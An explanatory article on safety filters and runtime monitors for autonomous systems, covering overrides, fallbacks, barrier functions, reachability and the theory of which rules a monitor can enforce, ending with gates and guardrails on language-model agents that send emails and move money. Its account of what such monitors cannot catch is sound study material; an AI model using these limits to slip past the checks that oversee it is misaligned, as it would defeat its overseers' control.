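# Is stopping a dangerous action enough? Overrides, fallbacks and prevention in autonomous systems

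## Overriding a dangerous action and designing the danger out

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents that send emails or edit files. The main controller, which chooses the actions, is often too complicated for anyone to check completely, especially when engineers trained it on data instead of writing it line by line. Many designers therefore add a safety layer, a separate component that checks each proposed action and can block or replace it.

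Intervention-based safety overrides actions while the system runs. Prevention-based safety uses design, training or operating limits so that dangerous proposals and situations seldom arise. How far overriding can work without prevention depends on practical considerations. A safety layer is usually much easier to verify than the controller it monitors, but a machine that halts in the wrong place can also hurt people.

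### The parts of a safety filter

*The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), divides such a layer into three parts. A monitor checks the proposed action, a fallback provides a cautious alternative, and a rule determines when the fallback replaces the normal action.

For example, a delivery robot might be travelling along a pavement at its full speed of 1.5 metres per second towards a kerb with a drop to the road. If it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.125 metres to stop. If it picks a new action ten times a second, it covers 15 centimetres in each control cycle at full speed. In each cycle, the monitor checks whether the robot could carry out the proposed action and still brake to rest before the edge. With 1.35 metres left it could, so the command to keep going passes. One cycle later, with 1.2 metres left, another cycle at full speed would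 leave 1.05 metres, which is too short to stop in. The switching rule discards the command, the fallback brakes, and the robot stops 7.5 centimetres from the edge.

The monitor has to check whether the robot can still avoid going over the kerb, not only whether a wheel is already over it. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, here any state with a wheel over the kerb. The safe set contains the states from which some available sequence of actions avoids the failure set forever. A robot half a metre from the kerb at full speed is in neither set, because no wheel is over the kerb yet but no available action can prevent it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

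A layer that refuses a command can veto it, replace it or switch to a fallback. A veto blocks the command and puts nothing in its place, so the outcome depends on what the motors do without a command. Some drives lock the wheels, but others let them roll, and the robot may still go over the kerb. A replacement is a different action, such as a turn along the kerb or a lower speed. Half a metre from the edge, the delivery robot can still stop from about 1 metre per second. Some of the filters that Hsu and colleagues review compute the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which gives a smoother ride than abrupt switching. A fallback is a whole behaviour, such as braking, holding still or pulling over, and it can also be used when the controller has failed and proposes nothing.

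Fallbacks are usually meant to bring a machine to a stable state, such as a safe state or a minimal risk condition. In a safe state, the machine can remain as it is without endangering anyone, like a saw with its blade stopped. A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle or robot tries to reach when it cannot continue its task. For driverless cars, there is dispute about which stops qualify.

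### Prevention first: the rule for machinery

Factory engineers have long had a fixed order for these measures. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), a general standard, puts inherently safe design first, which means eliminating a hazard or reducing its risk by changing the machine or the way it operates. Safeguarding comes next and covers what design cannot reasonably remove. Information for use, meaning signs, signals and instructions, comes last. For the delivery robot, safe design would include a lower top speed, a route that keeps two metres from any kerb, and a planner trained to prefer the middle of the pavement. An edge sensor wired to the brake would be a safeguard, while a flashing light and a page in the operator's manual would be information for use.

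An earlier edition, ISO (2003), justified the order on the grounds that measures built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas experience had shown that even good safeguards may fail or be violated and that people may not follow instructions. The draft of a new edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the same three steps and adds material on machine learning. It also tells designers to put safety first, followed by the machine's function, its usability and its cost. The revision is still under way. The British standards body, BSI, published a later draft, *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), on 20 July 2026.

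In this scheme a safety layer is a safeguard, so it ranks below design. The ranking is a rule of engineering practice and does not establish that a particular safeguard will be inadequate. It includes safeguards because design often leaves some danger behind.

### From the emergency stop to the shield

The simplest safety layer is an emergency-stop button, which a person monitoring the system presses to halt it. Older industries already use automatic versions. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) cite the trip systems that shut down nuclear reactors and the railway signals that turn to "stop" when equipment detects a fault.

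Chemical plants, oil and gas installations and nuclear sites use safety instrumented functions, each of which takes a specific action when specified conditions hold. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built one for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. It stops the robot when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. They formally verified the stopping logic and tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. The verification covers the decision to stop, but not low-level sensor processing or overall system safety. The rule does not include braking distance. A machine with the delivery robot's brakes could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were travelling at about 0.3 metres per second or slower.

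Stopping does not help a machine that needs active control to stay safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a Carnegie Mellon University software architecture that addressed this case. Its purpose was to let factories and armed forces install new control software without a bug bringing down the plant. Simplex divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states and the hazardous states between them. It includes a safety controller for equipment that is not fail-safe, which can do damage when part of it fails. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while visitors rewrote its control software and added any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the performance but not degrade it. The pendulum is a good test because it falls over if the safety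 layer only switches the motor off.

Lui Sha turned the design into a general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. A fast sorter that nobody can verify first sorts the list inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A simple check then confirms that the result is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the system uses a slow, verified sorter instead.

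Sorting is the easy case, because a failed attempt loses only time and the slow program can start with all the same items. A robot that has rolled a metre closer to the kerb cannot start again. For physical systems, Sha therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives every other command the benefit of the doubt. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose modern flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, derived from the older Boeing 747, could stabilise. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to autonomous systems that run on neural networks.

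The "shield" came from hardware verification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small correcting circuit to a design too complex to verify. Earlier methods could halt a program at the first violation, but a circuit must produce some output at every step, so a shield has to substitute a correct output at once, without knowing what comes next. The paper's example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield changes at least one of them to red. It also turns both lights red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and it requires a step with both lights red before green passes from one road to the other. As long as the controller follows these rules, the shield leaves its output alone, because the controller may be doing useful things that the rules don't cover, such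 as easing congestion.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shielding to controllers that learn by trial and error. They compute the shield in advance from the safety rules and a coarse model of the environment, treating the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. The shield can be placed after the learner, where it corrects unsafe choices, or before it, where it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from.

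A learner that picks from such a list never proposes a dangerous action, which is what prevention is supposed to achieve. Yet the same shield, placed after the learner to correct its choices, is clearly intervention. Cases like this make the labels "intervention-based" and "prevention-based" hard to define, and neither has a settled definition. ISO counts a device that holds a machine below a set speed as a safeguard, whereas a motor too weak to reach that speed would be safe design. Winther and Fredriksen instead distinguish assurance at design time from assurance at run time.

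It also matters how far ahead the filter looks. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal is detectable. A filter that slows the delivery robot twenty metres from the kerb overrides its commands, but it also keeps the robot from ever reaching the edge too fast, so it falls between overriding a dangerous action and designing the danger out. For any design, it is more useful to ask how early it acts and what it depends on when it does.

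### Which unsafe actions a veto can catch

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out a method for finding hazards in systems where controllers give commands. It defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The handbook sorts these actions into four kinds, a list it calls "provably complete", with subcategories such as braking too weakly or on one side only. In its worked example, the automatic brake of an airliner, unsafe actions include failing to brake after landing, braking during a normal take-off, braking too late after touchdown and releasing the brake too early.

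The delivery robot can commit all four, and a pure veto does not treat them alike.

| Kind of unsafe action | On the delivery robot | What a pure veto can do |
|---|---|---|
| A needed action is not given | The controller never brakes on a slope down to the kerb | Nothing: there is no brake command to block |
| A harmful action is given | The controller orders the robot over the edge | Block it, if there is room left and the wheels stop without a command |
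| An action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The robot starts across the road too early, or brakes too late | Hold back the early start; it cannot supply the late braking |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The brake lets go on a slope, or a turn towards the road continues | Cut off the turn; keep the brake on only if release is a separate command |

In the last row, a veto can refuse the early release if "start braking" and "stop braking" are separate commands, but not if braking is a continuous signal that lapses, because then there is no command to refuse. The first row has an exception for robots whose wheels lock whenever commands cease, where blocking the drive command does produce the missing braking. The veto is then acting as a fallback, because it triggers the lock that stops the robot.

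Replacements and fallbacks can cover every row, but they are also control actions, so they can be unsafe in the same four ways. For example, a fallback can brake when it should not, brake too late, or release too early. The handbook does not allow an analyst to drop an unsafe action from the list because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard may not work as intended.

### Whether a filter is enough

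Hobbs and colleagues make the most ambitious case for the filter. They argue that if its output is always verifiably safe, the whole system is safe for all time, whatever main controller the designer chooses. A mathematical proof supports this claim under stated assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. The approach is attractive in practice because testing alone cannot establish that a learned controller is good enough. Civil aviation tolerates about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and one machine would need more than 100,000 years to log that many. Verifying a filter gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and nobody has to repeat it after each software update. Winther and Fredriksen add that a misbehaving AI behind a sound safety function becomes a reliability problem. It trips the safety function too often, which is annoying and expensive, but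 dealing with that requires far less demanding evidence.

Supporters of filters also acknowledge their limits. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a filter does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller, and that its guarantees no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from the model. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot that never moves is safe from collisions, but that some customers would return it.

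The opposing view is that stopping only moves the hazard elsewhere. ISO lists falls caused by deceleration among the hazards that can appear unexpectedly, and braking during take-off endangers an airliner. A safety filter's guarantee covers only the failures that someone specified. If those are "wheel over the kerb" and "collision with a pedestrian", a robot can stop halfway across the road in front of an approaching van and still satisfy the filter. Stopping also leaves the controller unchanged. Hsu and colleagues describe the erratic motion that results when a controller keeps issuing commands that would take the system out of the safe set and the filter keeps correcting them. Each time this happens, the sensor and the brake have to work again.

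A defender of filters has a good answer to the van example, which is to add "standing in the road" to the failure set. Braking on the carriageway then no longer counts as a fallback, so the filter must keep the robot on the kerb unless it can reach the other side. Crossing an eight-metre road at 1.5 metres per second takes more than five seconds, so the filter needs a traffic forecast for that long and some assurance that the motor will not fail on the way. The filter now does much of its work while the robot is still on the pavement, before any dangerous action is under way, and its guarantee is only as reliable as the forecast.

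## Proofs that overriding actions can keep a system safe

If a system starts in a state from which it can stay safe, and a safety filter replaces every action that would lead out of such states, the system never fails, whatever the main controller outputs. The proof is short, but finding the safe states and the replacement actions for a real machine is much harder. Engineers have three main ways of doing it.

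### The invariance argument

Let x be the state of the system, meaning the numbers, such as position and speed, that determine what it can do next. In each control cycle the system takes an action u and meets a disturbance d, such as a gust of wind or an error in the model. The next state x′ is

x′ = f(x, u, d),

where f is the model of the machine and its surroundings, and d can be anything in a known set D.

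Let F be the failure set. A set of states Ω is controlled-invariant if there is a policy π, a rule that picks an action for each state, such that

f(x, π(x), d) is in Ω for every x in Ω and every d in D.

A system inside Ω can always stay there, whatever the disturbance. If Ω also has no states in common with F, it is a safe set. The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, because in each state the system can follow the policy of whichever set it is in. So there is one largest safe set, Ω*, which contains every state from which the system can avoid failure for ever. Hobbs and colleagues call it the viability kernel.

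The proof has three steps.

1. The system starts in Ω.
2. In any cycle that begins in Ω, the main controller proposes an action u. If f(x, u, d) is in Ω for every d in D, the filter passes u. If not, the filter applies π(x), which keeps the next state in Ω by definition. Either way, the next cycle also begins in Ω.
3. Step 2 applies to each cycle in turn, so the system is always in Ω. Because Ω and F do not overlap, the system never reaches F.

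The proof assumes nothing about the main controller, but it depends on the replacement action in step 2. A pure veto is enough only where doing nothing keeps the system in Ω, as it does for a robot arm at rest on a table but not for a car heading for a wall.

Hsu and colleagues apply the argument to Ω* itself to get a "perfect" filter, which overrides only the actions that would take the system out of Ω*. They argue that this filter still lets the system perform its task as well as it safely can.

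### Stopping in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. After the filter orders braking, 0.5 seconds pass before the brakes bite, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking, so it needs 43.3 m in all. For any speed v and gap g, a car that has not yet begun to brake is in the safe set if

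g ≥ 0.5v + v²/12.

Strictly, the state must also record how long ago the braking command was sent. A car 41.3 m away will stop in time if the command was sent 0.1 seconds ago, but not if it is sent only now.

Now suppose the safety layer is a veto that checks only whether the car would hit something in the next 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m in that time, so the veto does not act until the obstacle is 2 m away. The car then hits the obstacle at 20 m/s, before the brakes engage. Even brakes with no delay would only reduce the impact speed to 19.4 m/s.

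A filter that checks stopping distance works. If it runs ten times a second, it passes the command to keep going only when at least 43.3 m would remain after the next cycle, so it triggers braking once the gap is below 45.3 m.

The calculation depends on the road. If the surface is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 m to stop. A filter that still assumes 6 m/s² may order braking 43.3 m from the obstacle. The car uses 10 m of that during the delay and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The filter's logic is the same and the proof is still valid, but the filter's model of the road is wrong.

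### Reachability value functions

For a car on a straight road, the safe set takes one line of algebra. Most machines need a computer to find it, and reachability analysis does so directly. It starts from a margin function ℓ(x), which measures how far a state is from failure and is negative inside F. For the car, ℓ is the gap. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onwards, if it always takes the best action and always meets the worst disturbance. It satisfies

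V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The value of a state is therefore the smaller of its present margin and the worst-case value of the best available next state. A computer starts with V = ℓ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, working backwards in time, until the values stop changing. Ω* is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. For the car at 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, V is 16.7 m, the gap that would remain after a full stop.

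The filter passes a proposed action u if

min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0,

and otherwise applies the action with the highest worst-case value.

The alternating max and min come from the theory of pursuit games, which Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Isaacs showed how to turn the yes-or-no question of whether a pursuer catches an evader into a question of how close the pursuer gets. In a safety filter, the controller is the evader and the disturbance is the pursuer.

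The main drawback is that computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) used about 5.1 million grid points for a simulated robot with only three variables, two for position and one for heading. Six variables at 100 points each would need a trillion grid points, and Hsu and colleagues put the method's limit at about six variables.

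Borquez studied a different problem, the timing of the switch. Much of the theory assumes that the filter can switch at the exact moment V reaches zero, but a real filter can switch only when it updates. Between two updates, a system can pass from a safe state into one from which failure is unavoidable. At 0.3 m/s with an update every 0.4 seconds, Borquez's robot moves 12 cm between decisions, and the obstacles are only 20 cm across. Engineers usually trigger the filter early, by a margin they tune by hand.

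Borquez instead computes the margin. The expanded danger zone contains every state from which some action and some disturbance could make failure unavoidable within one update period. Outside that zone, the main controller can take any action until the next update. In an example with updates every 0.2 seconds, the robot hit an obstacle when the filter waited for the original boundary but avoided it when the filter used the expanded one. The proof relies on earlier work for the claim that the fallback, once active, keeps the robot safe. That claim comes from the theory of continuous switching, so a fallback that also holds each command fixed between updates needs a separate check.

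For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) did this for a car with eight state variables. Their filter also takes the shape of the track and the grip of the road as inputs. They tested it in simulation with a deliberately badly tuned controller, on 11 tracks the filter had not been trained on. The car left the track in every trial without the filter and in none with it.

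They then put the filter on a full-size car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the course. The driver reached 20.8 m/s but never left it. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way. This is strong experimental evidence but not a proof, because a trained network only approximates V, and Sahin and colleagues describe the learned safe set as uncertified.

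### Control barrier functions

The filter on that car does not wait for V to reach zero. It limits how fast V may fall, an idea that comes from control barrier functions. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. According to the history in Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the basic result dates from the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h never decreases at the edge. The modern version applies a condition everywhere in the set, so that the system slows its approach before it gets to the edge. In each cycle the filter solves

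minimise ½‖u − u_task‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u_task is the action the main controller proposes, ḣ is the rate at which h changes under action u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh for a constant γ. The filter applies the permitted action closest to the proposed one. For many machines, finding that action is a small quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every cycle.

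With γ = 0.3 per second and ten updates a second, h can lose at most 3% of its current value in each cycle, so if it starts positive, it never reaches zero. Hsu and colleagues prove that h stays positive for any γ below one divided by the update period, ignoring small errors in h between updates.

For the car, suppose h is the gap g and the filter can set the speed directly. The condition then becomes v ≤ 0.3g. The car may travel at 20 m/s until the gap shrinks to 66.7 m, but it must slow to 10 m/s by 33.3 m and 1 m/s by 3.3 m. To follow this limit, it has to brake at 6 m/s² at first and more gently later. The ride is smoother, but the filter steps in earlier. Doubling γ to 0.6 would let the car keep its speed until 33.3 m, but it would then have to brake at 12 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

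Ames and colleagues give a construction for machines with limited actuators. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve, and defines

h(x) = the smallest margin reached if the system carries out the manoeuvre from x.

Under mild conditions, this h is a valid barrier function, and the manoeuvre always satisfies its constraint. When the manoeuvre is full braking, h reproduces the stopping-distance rule.

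They also report the converse, that if some control law keeps the system inside a bounded, closed set with a smooth edge, the function that describes the set is a barrier function. The condition therefore doesn't rule out any such set that a controller could protect. It also pushes the system back towards the set if noise knocks it out.

Finding h is difficult in practice, since no general method works for complicated machines. A barrier also constrains only the quantities that appear in it. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives an example in which a filter enforces its constraint while the rest of the system's state grows without limit, and works out conditions that rule this out. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) reports that delay or error in carrying out the filter's corrections can destabilise a system that was stable without them, but only while the filter is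 intervening. The designer therefore has to test the machine with the filter intervening, even if it rarely does so in normal use.

### Predictive filters with a backup plan

A predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set in advance. In each cycle it searches for a complete plan that begins with the proposed action, or something close to it, and ends in that set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, begin with a version for a perfectly known system:

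minimise ‖u_task − u(0)‖ over plans u(0), …, u(N−1),

subject to x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)), every state and action within its limits, and x(N) in S.

S is a small set of states that engineers already know are safe, such as standing still. The filter applies only the first action, u(0), and plans again in the next cycle. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the last one. When that plan runs out, the system is in S, where a simple controller can keep it. A filter that finds a plan in the first cycle therefore always has a verified plan available.

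*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) states that a filter that relies on braking must look further ahead than the stopping time under maximum braking. The car needs 0.5 + 20/6 ≈ 3.83 seconds to stop, which rounds up to 39 cycles of 0.1 seconds. If the filter looked only two seconds ahead, no plan could end with the car at rest, even on an empty road.

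Wabersich and Zeilinger designed the full version for controllers that learn by trial and error on a machine whose behaviour is partly unknown. The filter keeps each plan some distance inside the limits to allow for errors in the model. It guarantees safety with a chosen probability, so failures can occur even if every assumption holds. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, with little initial data about how the pendulum moved.

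Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. A disturbance might push the system to a state from which no plan satisfies every limit, and the optimisation then has no solution. Their remedy is a second optimisation problem that allows violations but penalises them. It always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works, although the system may break a limit before it recovers.

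A system that stays within its safety limits can still oscillate inside them instead of settling down. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for being away from the desired state and requires that penalty to fall over time. The paper illustrates the method with a driver-assistance system that follows a reference path.

### Any fallback will do, in a small enough region

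Hsu and colleagues show that one theorem covers all three kinds of filter. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends it from robots to AI systems that interact with people. The theorem allows any fallback but requires a monitor that approves an action only if the fallback would still avoid the failure set afterwards. If the monitor approves the fallback at the start, and the filter lets through only approved actions, the system never enters the failure set. This holds for every main controller and for all human behaviour within the assumed bounds.

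The proof uses the same invariance argument, with Ω as the set of states from which the fallback succeeds. This set is controlled-invariant because a fallback that succeeds from one state also succeeds from the next state it leads to.

The guarantee therefore requires an accurate prediction of what the fallback will do, but the fallback itself need not be good. A weak fallback shrinks the region in which the system may operate. If the car's fallback brakes at only 2 m/s², it needs 110 m to stop from 20 m/s, and with 43.3 m of clear road the filter has to hold it to about 12 m/s. In the extreme case the fallback does nothing, like a pure veto. The theorem still holds, but only for states in which doing nothing is harmless, and that excludes most of the work many machines are meant to do.

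Bajcsy and Fisac want to apply safety filters to chatbots as well. In their example, a child asks an assistant for help preparing food. If the assistant recommends putting a bowl in the microwave, the child could use a metal one. A filter would predict that outcome and change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl. This is a proposal, and Bajcsy and Fisac note that earlier safety filters had been built only for physical systems. Because the monitor and the model of the user would both be learned, they expect statistical assurances, not hard guarantees, for the foreseeable future.

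### What the proofs assume

Each of these proofs rules out specified failures under specified operating conditions. Hsu and colleagues therefore reject the complaint that such proofs promise "absolute safety". The table shows what happens to the car at 20 m/s if the filter is set to order braking at 43.3 m but one of its assumptions is false.

| Assumption | How it fails | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
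| The failure set is right | It lists collisions with vehicles, and the obstacle is a fallen tree | 20 m/s |
| The model is valid | The brakes bite after 1 second, not 0.5 | 11.0 m/s |
| Sensing is accurate | The sensor reads 5 m too far | 7.7 m/s |
| The actuators are strong enough | Worn brakes give 4 m/s², not 6 | 11.5 m/s |
| The start is safe | Someone switches the filter on 30 m from the obstacle | 12.6 m/s |

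The proofs take the failure set as given. Sahin and colleagues define failure as the car's centre of gravity leaving the course, so a car with two wheels over the edge would still count as safe. The problem is worse for chatbots. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish true failures, such as psychological harm to a user, from failures the AI can infer. Their theorem covers only the second kind, so harm the AI fails to recognise does not count as a violation.

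The model includes the bounds on the disturbance, and Sahin and colleagues measured what happens when the model is wrong. In simulation, they gave the filter an incorrect friction coefficient, a measure of how well the tyres grip. The filter tolerated errors of about 0.10. When the true value was 0.92, an error of 0.20 put the car off the track in 40% of trials if the filter assumed too little grip and in 43% if it assumed too much. With an error of 0.30, the car left the track in about 90% of trials in either case.

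Surprisingly, assuming too little grip is also dangerous. In the braking example, it only makes the car stop early, but a filter that also steers chooses commands suited to a slippery road, and these can send the car off a road with more grip. Overestimating grip was clearly worse on more slippery surfaces. With a true value of 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of trials when the filter assumed 0.92 and in 17% when it assumed 0.52. On the real car, the researchers tested only assumed values between 0.80 and 1.00, where the simulation had predicted no failures, and the car stayed on the course.

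Sensing errors matter because the proof uses the true state, while the filter has only an estimate. One solution is to base the proof on the information the robot has. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in an unmapped but motionless environment is safe if it takes only actions that let it stop within space its sensors have already shown to be free. In fog that limits the view to 20 m, the same rule would limit the car to 12.8 m/s. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that slow perception can also invalidate a safety guarantee, and that a filter needs enough lead time to cover delays in both sensing and switching.

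Actuator limits can leave a filter with no permitted action, as with the barrier that required 12 m/s² from brakes that deliver 6. The proof fails at step 2 because no replacement action exists. For one class of systems with a single control input, *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) derives an exact test of whether the safety constraints and the actuator limits are compatible. Its guarantee holds only while they remain compatible.

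The last assumption is that the system starts in a safe state. A ground robot can usually meet it by switching on at rest in a clear space. It is harder to meet when a filter takes over from another system or restarts while the machine is moving, because the machine may already be too close to an obstacle to stop in time. In that case, the fallback can still reduce the damage. In the table, braking from 30 m away cuts the impact speed from 20 to 12.6 m/s, but no action prevents the collision.

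## Proofs of what overriding actions cannot guarantee

The invariance argument covers only requirements that the system never enter a listed set of states. It does not cover requirements such as a delivery robot reaching the customer or a lift coming when someone calls it. Research on runtime enforcement, in which software monitors a program and steps in before it breaks a rule, has established which requirements such software can secure. Physics adds further limits for machines that move.

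### Rules a monitor can enforce by halting

A safety property is a rule of the form "nothing bad ever happens", such as "the program never sends a message after reading a private file". A liveness property has the form "something good eventually happens", such as "everyone who calls the lift eventually gets it". If a run is the finite or endless sequence of actions a program takes, the exact definitions are:

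- A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite opening part after which no continuation can put things right.
- A rule is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that check each step of a program and halt it when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor checks only one run, so each run must satisfy or break the rule on its own. The monitor has no information about future steps, so it must reject a run that breaks the rule now, even if later steps would repair the violation, because the program might stop before taking them. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these three conditions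 is a safety property.

In Schneider's example of a shop, a monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except serve that customer, because it can halt the seller at any other action. But the seller can stop altogether and keep the money without breaking this rule. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property, so no halting monitor can enforce it.

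An obvious reply is to set a deadline. "Service within ten seconds of payment" is a safety property, because the end of the tenth second without service is a definite bad event. Schneider pointed out that this does not help, since a monitor can stop the program but not the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this point into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

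- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough time has passed.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce this. After three clock ticks without a delivery the rule still holds, so there is no violation to stop. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block a tick.

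The requirement to "brake within half a second of detecting an obstacle" is like the second rule. A veto cannot enforce it, but a layer that can apply the brakes itself can, because it can brake before the half second is up. This works only if the layer is able to take the required action. For example, a safety layer cannot deliver goods that are out of stock.

### Monitors that hold actions back

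A monitor with more powers can enforce more than safety properties. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They required enforcement to be sound, meaning that the output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule comes through unchanged.

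An edit automaton can work like a database transaction. It withholds a doubtful action while letting the program continue as if the action had gone through. Once the whole withheld sequence obeys the rule, the automaton releases it. This technique enforces every safety property that a computer can check, provided that doing nothing satisfies the rule. It also enforces some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

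It does not enforce all of them. One example is the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, such as a file. If there is only one resource, the automaton withholds the opening until the closing arrives. But with two, the program can open the second before closing the first, reopen the first before closing the second, and so on forever. This run is valid because the program eventually closes everything it opens, but some resource is always open, so the automaton can never release what it is holding.

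Withholding an action also requires that nobody outside the system needs it in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. They add that some actions have a different effect if they come later. For example, a command to turn left that arrives two seconds late may put a car into a wall.

### Gates in front of irreversible actions

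In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a setting where withholding is impossible. A software agent built on a language model sends emails and moves money. A gate allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect, and nobody can undo the action afterwards.

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to any factual questions the rule raises, and that at least one run satisfies the rule. A gate can then enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if

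1. the rule is a safety property, and
2. a program can determine, from the actions so far, whether the rule is already beyond repair.

A daily limit on transfers to each recipient passes both tests, because the gate can keep a running total and block any transfer that would exceed the limit. The rule "send nothing after the user revokes access" also passes both.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first test, and no gate can enforce it. Suppose that in one run the agent pays and later confirms. This run obeys the rule, so a transparent gate must let the payment through. In a second run, the agent pays and then does nothing more. When the payment comes up for approval, the gate has the same information as in the first run, so it lets this payment through too. After that, the gate has nothing to block and nobody can recall the money. No confirmation follows,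 so the rule is broken.

Blocking the payment would spoil the first run, in which the agent was going to confirm. Replacing it with a different action would also spoil that run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment would not fix the original problem. Ray shows that a gate that decides at random does no better. An edit automaton could solve the problem by withholding the payment until the agent confirmed, but the gate has to decide immediately.

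The general proof follows the same pattern. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though, after any finite number of steps, that run could still have gone on to satisfy it. Transparency requires the gate to allow each step, so the gate allows the whole run.

Ray rules out only soundness and transparency together. A gate that blocks every payment never breaks the confirmation rule, but it also stops every legitimate payment. A designer can instead change the rule to "no payment without a prior confirmation", a safety property that a gate can enforce. Another option is a preventive design that gives the agent a single tool to pay and confirm in one step. Both solutions require the agent to control the confirmation. If the confirmation has to come from the seller after the money arrives, no gate on the agent can make the seller send it.

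The assumption about correct answers is also hard to meet. "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" is a safety property, but to enforce it the gate must recognise personal data, and a classifier will sometimes get this wrong.

Ray shows that if a rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules forbids anything at all. A more limited language, whose counters only go up, avoids this problem and can still express spending limits and revoked access.

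### When doing nothing causes harm

Blocking is a safe default for Ray's gate because a blocked action has no effect on the outside world and so cannot break a rule that has not already been broken. Ray states that this part of the theory leaves out the delay a block causes, the agent's retries and any change in its behaviour after a refusal.

A moving body has no such default, so a pure veto cannot protect a car heading for a wall. In Basin and colleagues' terms, the car's motion is like the clock, because a safety layer can observe it but not forbid it.

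*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to guardrails, the safety layers around language-model agents. Most guardrails respond to danger by refusing, but refusing to steer a car away from an obstacle can cause a crash. The paper also describes a shopping agent that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. If this agent has already ordered a sofa, and the payment due on Friday will take the balance below that level, blocking further purchases won't help, and someone has to cancel the order.

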